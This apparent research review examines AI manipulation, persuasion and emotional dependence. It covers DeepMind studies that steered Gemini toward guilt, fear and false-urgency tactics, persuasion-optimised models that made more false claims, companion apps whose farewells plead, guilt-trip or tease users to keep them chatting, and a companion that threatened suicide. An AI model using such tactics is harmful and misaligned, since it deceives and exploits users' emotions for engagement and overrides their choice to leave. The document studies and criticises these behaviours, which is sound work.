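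Suppose a charity sends Maya a true and moving story about a sick child, with an accurate statement of what $20 buys. She cries and donates. She can see that the letter is an appeal for money, and her pity fits the facts, so this is fair persuasion on both accounts. Now suppose the charity chose that story because it had bought data showing that Maya's brother died of the same disease. On Noggle's account, there is still little to object to, since her beliefs are true and her sadness fits the facts. On the hidden-influence account, the letter is objectionable, which seems right because Maya would probably feel used if she found out, even if she didn't regret the donation.

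A man who wants to stop smoking might choose a coaching app that makes him feel guilty when he slips. Because he chose it for this, the influence isn't hidden. Whether the guilt is faulty depends on what the app tells him. If he promised his daughter that he would stop, some guilt is reasonable. If the app tells him that one cigarette proves he doesn't love her, the guilt rests on a falsehood, and his consent doesn't change that. But he might have asked the app to exaggerate, as some people set their clocks ten minutes fast. The exaggeration is then closer to a plan he is carrying out on himself, provided he can switch it off.

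A companion app that pleads when Maya says good night is harder to explain as hidden influence, because she can see the plea. Defenders of the hidden-influence account can reply that she doesn't see the company's motive, which is to earn money from her time. Noggle's account explains the wrong more directly, because the plea makes Maya feel guilty about hurting someone when, as far as anyone can show, nobody is hurt.

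In the last case, a user tells a chatbot that she is thinking of ending her life and is about to log off. The chatbot urges her to stay while she contacts a crisis line. It hides nothing and her danger is real, so it does nothing wrong on either account. If it falsely said that a counsellor was about to join the conversation, it would be manipulating her, though many people would excuse the lie if it saved her life. Manipulation always counts against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. The excuse fails if the chatbot keeps her talking without directing her to anyone who can help, because the extra time then benefits the app and may delay her rescue.

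### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

People who manipulate others usually do so on purpose, and Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *deliberately* getting around a person's capacity to reason. Nobody has shown that a language model does anything deliberately in that sense, so a strict reading of this definition would exclude every chatbot.

A company that instructs a model to make users feel guilty is intentionally manipulating them through the model. It is harder to say who is manipulating users when a companion chatbot pleads with them or claims to have feelings, if this behavior emerged from training without anyone planning it.

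Michael Klenk proposed in 2022 that manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the manipulator wants an effect and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person good reasons. Training an AI can fit this definition even if the AI has no inner life, because training can select replies by their effect on the user without checking whether they gave the user a good reason.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, their system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With open models, this increased the change in people's opinions by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had told the system to mislead anyone.

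Klenk's account needs a limit so that it doesn't count rainy weather as manipulation, since rain also affects people's decisions without giving them reasons. One sensible limit is to count only processes that somebody built and can change. As with deception, once a company knows about the effect, it can no longer call it an accident.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published results from nine studies that tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. The studies had 10,101 participants: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each country had one study on public policy, one on investing and one on health supplements.

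Participants first marked their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy or for a riskier investment fund. For half of these participants, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics (the *steered* condition). For the other half, they told it not to deceive people or invent information (the *unsteered* condition).

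Participants then gave their opinion again and made two choices. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a non-profit. In the other studies, they could ask to speak to an adviser, and invest their bonus in a fund or give it up for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had invented the non-profits, funds and supplements, and told participants this afterwards.

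The team measured *propensity*, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, by having another model check the policy conversations for eight of them: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, creating doubt about a person's surroundings, creating doubt about their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one appeared in 30.3% of steered replies and 8.8% of unsteered ones. The team also measured *efficacy*, which is how much the model's influence changes people, using the cards as the baseline. The table shows the statistically significant differences.

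| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held the same view more strongly | Both AI groups above cards | Steered above unsteered, and both above cards | Unsteered below cards |
| Switched sides | Both AI groups above cards | Both AI groups above cards | Steered above unsteered and cards |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | Both AI groups above cards | None | None |
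| Gave up or staked money | None | Both AI groups above cards | None |

In the policy studies, the researchers measured both manipulative tactics and outcomes. Steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics but had no detectable effect on any outcome. Steering clearly helped in only two cases, one in finance and one in health.

Part of the explanation may be that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common tactics, so much of the manipulation that steering added may have had no effect or backfired. These are only correlations, though, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have appealed to guilt because someone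 was already resisting.

The measure of efficacy also counts persuasion of every kind, so if the unsteered model changed someone's mind with a sound argument, that counted as much as doing so through fear. The study therefore shows that a one-sided chatbot often persuades people better than one-sided cards, but not how much of the difference came from manipulation. A chatbot that openly stated its goal and argued honestly would have been a useful comparison. The 8.8% is also a poor guide to ordinary use, where models don't usually have a covert goal.

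The model did best in finance and worst in health. Its safety training may have made it cautious about health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. It also had a harder standard to beat there, since the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to act in the policy and health studies, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Because the researchers pooled the experimental groups for these comparisons, the gaps may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give up a bonus, not only how easily a chatbot sways them.

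A developer who only counts tactics could miss a model that persuades people unfairly in other ways, and measuring only whether people change their minds would miss failed attempts, which are still process harm. The DeepMind team did not test companionship or romance, where a chatbot can also appeal to the user's concern for the chatbot.

### What companion apps do when users leave

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues studied what happens when people say goodbye to an AI companion. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11% and 20% of users say goodbye before leaving, depending on the data. A goodbye makes manipulation easier to identify because the user has just said what she wants. It also gives an app that earns money from engagement a sign that she is about to leave.

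The researchers audited six apps. They had a GPT model play the user, exchange four rounds of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people independently coded the replies. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, produced none. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they seem to be part of the apps' default behaviour rather than a response to a long relationship.

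Published accounts of this audit give different totals. An early version of the 2025 working paper reported 43%, while the revised version reports 37.4%, or 374 of 1,000 replies. The Gazette gives just over 37%, and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a notice for an August talk by De Freitas, gives "over one-third". The revised figure excludes Flourish. Including it would lower the figure to 31%, so the exclusion can't explain the drop from 43%. A change in coding is more likely the reason, since the revised analysis keeps only replies on which both coders agreed. Some summaries say that five of six apps manipulate users and others say that all five do because only the former count Flourish.

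The team then ran three experiments with a combined final sample of 3,458 American adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. They then received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table combines the results with those of the audit.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
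| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Acts as if the user may not leave | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claims that leaving will hurt it | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

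All five tactics kept people chatting longer. Hinting that the user would miss something produced the widely reported 14-fold increase in messages. The multiple is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 80 seconds.

Hints kept people in the conversation by making them curious. The other tactics worked partly through anger, which led people to write more messages but not to spend more time, a pattern consistent with briefly telling the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and guilt had no measurable role. Among people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave and 43% answered politely. A company would be wrong to treat their extra messages as a sign of satisfaction.

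Another experiment found that hints worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye and the companion's reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 when the companion acted as if the user couldn't leave, and 70 when it claimed to be hurt. After a hint it was 43, no different from neutral. Customers may therefore quit an app over clingy replies but not over hints, the tactic that keeps people longest. This fits the hidden-influence account well. Recognising the tactic may also be a defence, since the HBS AI Institute notes that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation once they perceive manipulative intent.

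People may feel little guilt after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar companion, but those in long relationships with one might feel more. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Some had comforted companions that repeatedly asked for reassurance. One woman had decided to delete her app but began to doubt the decision after the companion said goodbye. When another tried to break up with a companion that insulted her, it threatened suicide.

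Most of these people volunteered or had posted about their relationships online, so the interviews can't show how common such behaviour is, but they do show that guilt and fear can affect users in ways a short experiment would miss. The companion that threatened suicide was a user-made character based on a mentally ill person in a book. It could have made the threat without anyone at the company planning it, but the company could have stopped its characters from making such threats.

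*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a 2026 review summarised by the HBS AI Institute, gives one reason these pleas work: companions appear to need care as well as give it, so users can feel responsible for them. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, recommends that a companion show no jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves. Flourish's results suggest that this is achievable. Developers can also test general assistants for the problem. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a judge model to look for uninvited "engagement hooks", including cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence and promises to be always available. This measures the assistant's tendency to use these hooks, so it would catch a plea even if the user ignored it.

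### Feelings, personal data or facts?

Keeping someone in a chat for another minute is easier than changing what they believe. To test what changes beliefs, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They compared participants' final opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible changed opinions by 8.3 percentage points on average. The table shows how much different changes added to a model's persuasive effect.

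| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Choosing the replies predicted to persuade most (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Training with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

Telling the model to use facts was more persuasive than any other strategy tested, including storytelling. Two techniques based on psychology did worse than simply telling the model to persuade: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experience. Each additional factual claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. An instruction to use facts may also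 change a model's tone or confidence, so the claims themselves may not account for the whole effect.

Other research also suggests that emotional appeals are less effective than they seem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two studies in which emotionally framed AI messages persuaded people less than reasoned ones. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people rated personal stories as a chatbot's most persuasive strategy, but changed their position most often when it pointed them to real sources. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot asked for charitable donations. Emotional language changed how much people trusted it, but had no consistent effect on what they gave.

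The evidence is more divided on whether using personal data makes messages more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and others, which found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The findings conflict partly because "personalised" means different things in different studies. Hackenburg and colleagues used people's stated opinions and reasons, and in some tests facts such as age and party, which may reveal less than a personality profile. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that language models wrote better donation appeals than people did across levels of personalisation, so their advantage doesn't seem to depend on tailoring.

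Wei and colleagues tested a more intimate kind of data. They had 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argue with a chatbot, which in half of the conversations received measurements of their heart rate and pupils. While participants didn't know about this, they rated the chatbot 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across the whole study, people moved towards its view in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. The odds of moving were therefore about three times as high:

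(25/22) / (12/34) ≈ 3.2.

The effect is large, but the study is small and may not show that reading emotions helped. The chatbot received the data together with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the instructions could have caused the effect. It also asked fewer questions in those conversations, and may have persuaded people by sounding more certain. The result is a good reason to test bodily data on more people, with the instructions held constant.

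A model may not need to understand people well to persuade them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had persuaders argue for one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. One target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. When OpenAI's o3 had to discover the program's information and preferences, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. Yet o3 persuaded human targets better than human persuaders did, especially when it could see what the targets knew and valued. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 succeeded through rhetoric and other methods that don't require working out what is in someone's mind.

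Whether AI is more persuasive than people depends on the setting. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found too little evidence to conclude that they differ overall. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than experts in conversation. Conversation seems to matter a great deal. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and at least a third of the effect remained a month later.

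AI mostly uses factual claims to persuade people, but that doesn't mean it mostly persuades them fairly. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would change opinions by 15.9 points, and that it made about 22 factual claims per conversation, almost 30% of them inaccurate. The false claims seem to be a by-product, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. But the listener still ends up with false beliefs, and the study's conversations lasted only nine minutes on average, which leaves little time to check 22 claims. True claims can also mislead. In Moore and colleagues' game with the program, the persuader could win only by withholding facts that would have led its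 target to choose a different proposal. Testing only for guilt, fear and pleading would miss both the false claims and the withheld facts.

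## Attachment and emotional dependence

People can grow fond of a chatbot that never flatters or manipulates them. Experiments show that a friendlier chatbot makes people more attached within four weeks. There is less evidence that this attachment pulls them away from friends and family, and much of that evidence comes from comparing heavy users with light ones. Chatbots relieve loneliness, at least briefly, and some designed for therapy have reduced depression. When a company changes or withdraws a companion chatbot, some users describe the loss as a death, and companies have done little to prepare for this.

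### When attachment becomes dependence

*Attachment* is an emotional bond in which someone seeks closeness and comfort from another and misses them when they are absent. *Emotional dependence* occurs when someone struggles to control or give up their reliance on a source of comfort, and that reliance damages other parts of their life. Most people are attached to somebody and benefit from it, so missing a chatbot doesn't make someone dependent on it.

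Ordinary reliance does not make a person's life worse. If Maya always calls her sister after a bad day, she would struggle without those calls, but they do her no harm. Heavy use refers only to how much someone uses a chatbot, not whether they depend on it. A novelist may spend six hours a day working on a manuscript with a chatbot and forget about it at the weekend, while someone else may panic if she misses her twenty minutes a night. *Addiction* is compulsive use that continues despite serious harm, and it need not involve comfort. The World Health Organization recognises gambling and gaming disorders but no chatbot disorder, so "addicted to AI" is a description rather than a diagnosis.

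*New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher in China who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks it about the weather and thanks it for the answer, which is no more than a pleasant habit. Suppose instead that a woman her age can't leave her flat, talks to a companion app for hours and would be miserable without it. If nobody else visits her, she loses nothing by using the app, so she isn't dependent on it in this sense. She would become dependent if she began refusing lifts to a lunch club to stay in with the app. Applying the definition therefore requires some idea of what her life would be like without it.

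Calling someone dependent on an AI implies that the reliance itself is causing some of the harm. A fifteen-year-old boy who stops answering his friends, talks to an AI character until three in the morning, and has twice deleted and reinstalled the app seems to fit every part of the definition. But if those friends were bullying him, losing touch with them may be good for him. And if depression made him both avoid his friends and turn to the app, his use of the app may be a symptom.

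The easiest case to judge is a man who chats with an AI companion every evening but still sees his friends, sleeps well and barely thinks about the app on holiday. He may be attached to it, but he isn't dependent on it. The only doubt is whether he would notice a gradual loss, such as no longer phoning people.

Researchers' questionnaires measure only parts of emotional dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured it by asking about distress at separation and needing the chatbot, and measured compulsive or harmful use separately. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the main measure of attachment was how sad people felt when their conversations ended. A high score on either measure could reflect attachment without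 harm, so trials that report "dependence" may be reporting something milder.

### How a bond forms

According to attachment theory, people in distress seek out someone who makes them feel safe, and come to depend on whoever does so consistently. A chatbot is always available. Someone can write to it at two in the morning, when they wouldn't wake their sister, and each time it calms them they have more reason to go back. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites research by Xie and Pentina, who found that people became attached to chatbots when they were distressed, lacked company and felt that the replies offered support.

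When Kirk and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants a model that could draw on their earlier conversations, this had little effect on most outcomes. Memory might be expected to strengthen the bond, because a chatbot that asks how a talk with a manager went seems to have been thinking about the user. Participants did notice the memory, rating it at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for a model without access to past chats. Warm models also seemed more personalised, even without that access. An attentive manner mattered more than actual recall, at least over four weeks.

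When an AI companion agrees with its user, the relationship lacks the friction found in most friendships. In *Emotional AI and the Rise of Pseudo-Intimacy*, Babu, Joseph and colleagues (2025) share Mlonyeni's worry that this leaves people less prepared for real friends, and add that people don't have to give a companion anything in return. They present the harm as a prediction to test, since most research covers only short periods.

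Self-disclosure builds closeness between people in steps. One person confides something, the other responds well, and the first confides more. People seem to take the first step with chatbots almost automatically. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, well above the other signs of attachment. Those assigned to emotional topics grew more comfortable than those assigned to politics, and the gap widened from 4 to 9 points over the month.

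It is less clear that confiding in a chatbot leads people to use it more. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. People who used it intensively at first tended to confide more later, but those who confided more at first didn't go on to use it more intensively. Confiding may therefore reflect a bond more than it creates one.

### The argument for limiting attachment

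The case against building systems that invite attachment runs as follows:

1. Warm, always-available chatbots make people attached to them.
2. This attachment displaces contact with other people.
3. Losing that contact harms users.
4. Developers can limit attachment without doing more harm than good.
5. So developers should limit it.

Critics often leave out the fourth premise, but the argument needs it. A chatbot could take an hour a day from someone's time with friends and still be worth keeping if it prevented a worse loss, or if attachment couldn't be limited without making it useless.

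Another objection to limiting attachment is that it interferes with adults' autonomy. Adults may spend their evenings on novels, gardening or prayer, even if they see less of their friends as a result, and we don't expect novelists to make their books less absorbing. This is a good reason not to forbid adults from having AI companions, but a weaker reason to leave the design alone, because the company has already chosen how warm the chatbot is and what it does when someone wants to leave. Users rarely know about these choices, so limiting attachment by design need not override anything they decided.

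### Do warm chatbots make people attached?

Kirk and colleagues have the best evidence for the first premise. They identified a pattern of activity inside the language model Llama-3.1-70B that corresponds to seeking a relationship, which shows up as humour, claims of feelings and interest in the user. They then added or subtracted that pattern in measured amounts:

new activity = original activity + λ × relationship-seeking pattern.

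This gave them five versions, from very cold (λ = −1) to very warm (λ = +1). They assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk with for five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, making 3,534 participants in all.

On 100-point scales, people who used warm models felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 10 points better understood than people who used cold ones. They were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, though warmth made no detectable difference to that inclination after the single conversation. Attachment was strongest at a moderate warmth setting, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also rated the warmth of 100 leading models. The typical 2025 release scored about 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer,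 so ordinary assistants were approaching the level that produced the most attachment.

Meanwhile, people's enjoyment declined. Warm models started with an 11-point lead over cold ones for being engaging, but after 20 conversations the lead was 4 points. Psychologists distinguish *liking* an experience from *wanting* more of it, and a growing gap between them is one sign of dependence. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less. They express the effect of warmth as the number of people who must use a warm model, instead of a cold one, for one more person to show this pattern:

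number needed = 1 / (share with warm models − share with cold models).

The answer was 23, a difference of about 4 percentage points. It was 11, or about 9 points, when warm models used to discuss emotional topics were compared with cold models used for politics. These figures don't show that one user in 11 becomes dependent, because the pattern is two trends over a month, and random variation will produce it in some people. The rise in sadness also came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access and some regret would be normal.

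Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, found evidence that warmth does not always increase emotional dependence. They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On a five-point scale of emotional dependence, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower than text users, and people with the neutral voice scored 0.07 lower.

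However, these comparisons adjust for how long people talked, which the voice itself affected. People spent about six minutes a day with the engaging voice and a little over four with text. The adjustment leaves out any dependence that the voice caused by keeping people talking, so these figures are weaker evidence than a simple comparison of the randomised groups would be.

The two trials compared personal topics with different kinds of conversation, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence with personal topics than with open-ended chats, in which people could also discuss their private lives. Kirk and colleagues found more reliance with personal topics than with debates about government policy. Overall, the first premise is well supported for warmth in text, but less so for voice.

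### Do chatbots take the place of people?

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also tests the second premise. Warm models made people more attached, so if attachment displaced human contact within a month, people who used warm models should have ended the trial lonelier or less connected. Their combined score for loneliness and social connection differed from that of people who used cold models by only 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. But the conversations lasted five to ten minutes, which left plenty of time for friends, so the result is weak evidence about someone who spends four hours a night with a companion.

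In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not randomise how long people used it, so loneliness may have made people chat more, or something else, such as a break-up during the month, may have caused both. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether it caused either change, and the time of year could explain both.

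In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and MIT studied ordinary use. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness or affection. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and received 4,076 replies to a survey. Even among the heavy users, most rarely or never showed a given sign. In the top tenth the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations.

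An average can therefore hide serious harm to a small group. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand became dependent, more than 400,000 people would be affected. We can't tell from the study whether anyone did, because a classifier can detect loneliness in a conversation but not its cause.

Zhang and colleagues followed people who had chosen a companion service, which makes their study more relevant to strong attachment. Of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 answered a second survey about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at that point spent less time with people in person, and people who spent less time in person reported lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the part of the association that runs through human contact:

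−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02 standard deviations.

That is small, and although the study lasted a year, the researchers measured in-person contact only at the end, along with the chatbot use and well-being it is supposed to connect. People may turn to chatbots because they see few friends. Initial chatbot use had no direct link with later well-being. Almost two-thirds of the original participants dropped out, mostly because they left the survey platform, so those who remained may not be typical.

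In a trial published in November 2026, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the trial, when they could use AI again, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They didn't work less, and their mood and general well-being didn't detectably change.

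A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If loneliness scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the two-week group would be less lonely than a random member of the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if giving up AI did nothing. The effect may also have other causes. Participants knew what they had given up, and those who complied for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, versus under $6 for one day. Some said they had spent less time on their devices. A fifth of participants had dropped out by the end of the trial, more of them from the one-day group.

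About 84% of the participants in this trial used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only about 3% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that, without AI, they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. So chatbots may well displace human contact, but they seem to do it partly by answering questions, with no attachment involved, and making ChatGPT colder wouldn't restore the conversations lost this way.

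| Study | Participants | What the researchers randomised | Effect of the assignment | Links that they did not randomise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 for four weeks | Text or voice, and topic | Less dependence with voice than text, at equal usage | Longer use: lonelier, less social, more dependent |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for four weeks, 1,506 for one conversation | Warmth, topic and memory | More attachment with warm models, but no clear change in emotional or social health | More sadness at endings: more interest in future AI companionship |
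| Zhao and colleagues | 625 for two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Less lonely and more contact after two weeks, well-being unchanged | Having had ChatGPT for longer: larger fall in loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 after a year | Nothing | None | More intensive use: less contact, lower well-being |
| Phang and colleagues (usage study) | About 6,000 heavy voice users | Nothing | None | Seeing ChatGPT as a friend: more emotional conversations |

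The third premise, that losing human contact harms people, is plausible given what else is known about friendship. The harm measured in these studies is small, and it shows up more in loneliness than in mood or general well-being. The fourth premise also has some support. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found cold models as helpful as warm ones, and their liking for the cold models grew over the month. A developer could therefore make an assistant somewhat cooler without making it much worse for most users. People who came for comfort would lose more, and the benefits they get from warmth also count.

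### What people gain

Julian De Freitas, who led the audit of companion apps' farewells, has also studied whether companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) recounts that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion, both immediately and over a week, largely because they felt heard. Talking to one helped more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

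The same review, however, describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned person. The human pairs had an advantage because they had brief face-to-face contact first, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions.

These results are compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, which found no lasting benefit. Warm models improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than cold ones, but this advantage faded over the month. The trial also compared warm chatbots with cold ones, not with an evening alone. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the group that had only one conversation suggests that the emotional conversations failed to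 help, rather than caused harm. But relief can matter even if it is temporary, as with a painkiller for a headache.

Chatbots designed for treatment have stronger results. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues tested one called Therabot in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used it for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Waiting lists make treatments look good, because people on them know they are getting nothing. Staff also supervised the chatbot throughout. Even so, a difference of 3.5 points would matter to most patients.

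*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that a wellness-oriented companion app improved the emotional and general well-being of students without a diagnosis over six weeks, compared with students who weren't assigned the app.

Patients can also form a bond with a therapy chatbot, and they often do better when they trust whoever treats them. But that bond is meant to support the treatment, which succeeds when the patient needs it less. A companion app that charges by the month makes more money the longer the user stays. The results for Therabot are therefore weak evidence of whether an ordinary companion app would help someone with depression.

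### Minors and people in distress

Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support. The trials described above studied adults, so there is almost no randomised evidence on whether teenagers become more attached than adults or are harmed more by it.

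There are still reasons to be more careful with adolescents than with adults. They learn to manage friendships partly by quarrelling and making up, and a companion that never takes offence offers no practice at this. They also have less say over their circumstances and less experience of how relationships end. But a shy teenager may rehearse a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then have it with a friend. A companion that encourages the teenager to talk to the friend is much easier to defend than one that acts as a boyfriend. China now bars virtual romantic partners and relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026).

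Isolated or distressed adults stand to benefit most from an AI companion, but they are probably also the most at risk of harm. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews earlier findings that companions can help isolated people feel heard, but that heavy, dependent use can make loneliness worse, especially for people with little human support. Consistent with this, people with a stronger tendency towards attachment were lonelier at the end of the trial by Fang and colleagues, though this result was exploratory.

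Babu and colleagues suggest looking at whether the chatbot supplements other support or replaces it. They would worry less about someone with close friends who chats during the day than about someone with few friends whose late-night use keeps growing. A company can see when and how much people use the chatbot, but not whether they have close friends, so it would have to ask or guess. Guessing means inferring people's emotional state from their private messages, which raises problems of accuracy and privacy.

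Attachment to a chatbot could help or harm someone in crisis. A person may tell a chatbot she trusts, and nobody else, that she is having suicidal thoughts. The chatbot can then direct her to help. If it fails to, her trust in it may have kept her from telling someone who would have done so.

### When a companion changes or disappears

In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions. The companions still worked, but users described them as cold or "lobotomized". Later that year the companion app Soulmate closed, and some users held digital funerals. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed access to GPT-4o, many people protested that they had lost a friend, although OpenAI had never marketed GPT-4o as one. The company soon restored it for paying customers.

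The largest such event may have come in 2026. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent pulled companion apps because of a new Chinese rule. The rule took effect on 15 July and forbids AI tools to "induce emotional dependence or addiction", according to TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’*. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes one woman, Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Others spoke of an "emotional void" in Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

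News stories tend to feature the most upset people. To look for a wider pattern, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed, restricted or closed an AI companion. For 19 of them, it analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. It used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for other events at the time.

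Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change. The increases tended to be larger when the change cut off the ways people had related to their companion. For several outcomes, they also tended to be larger when the company gave little help with the transition.

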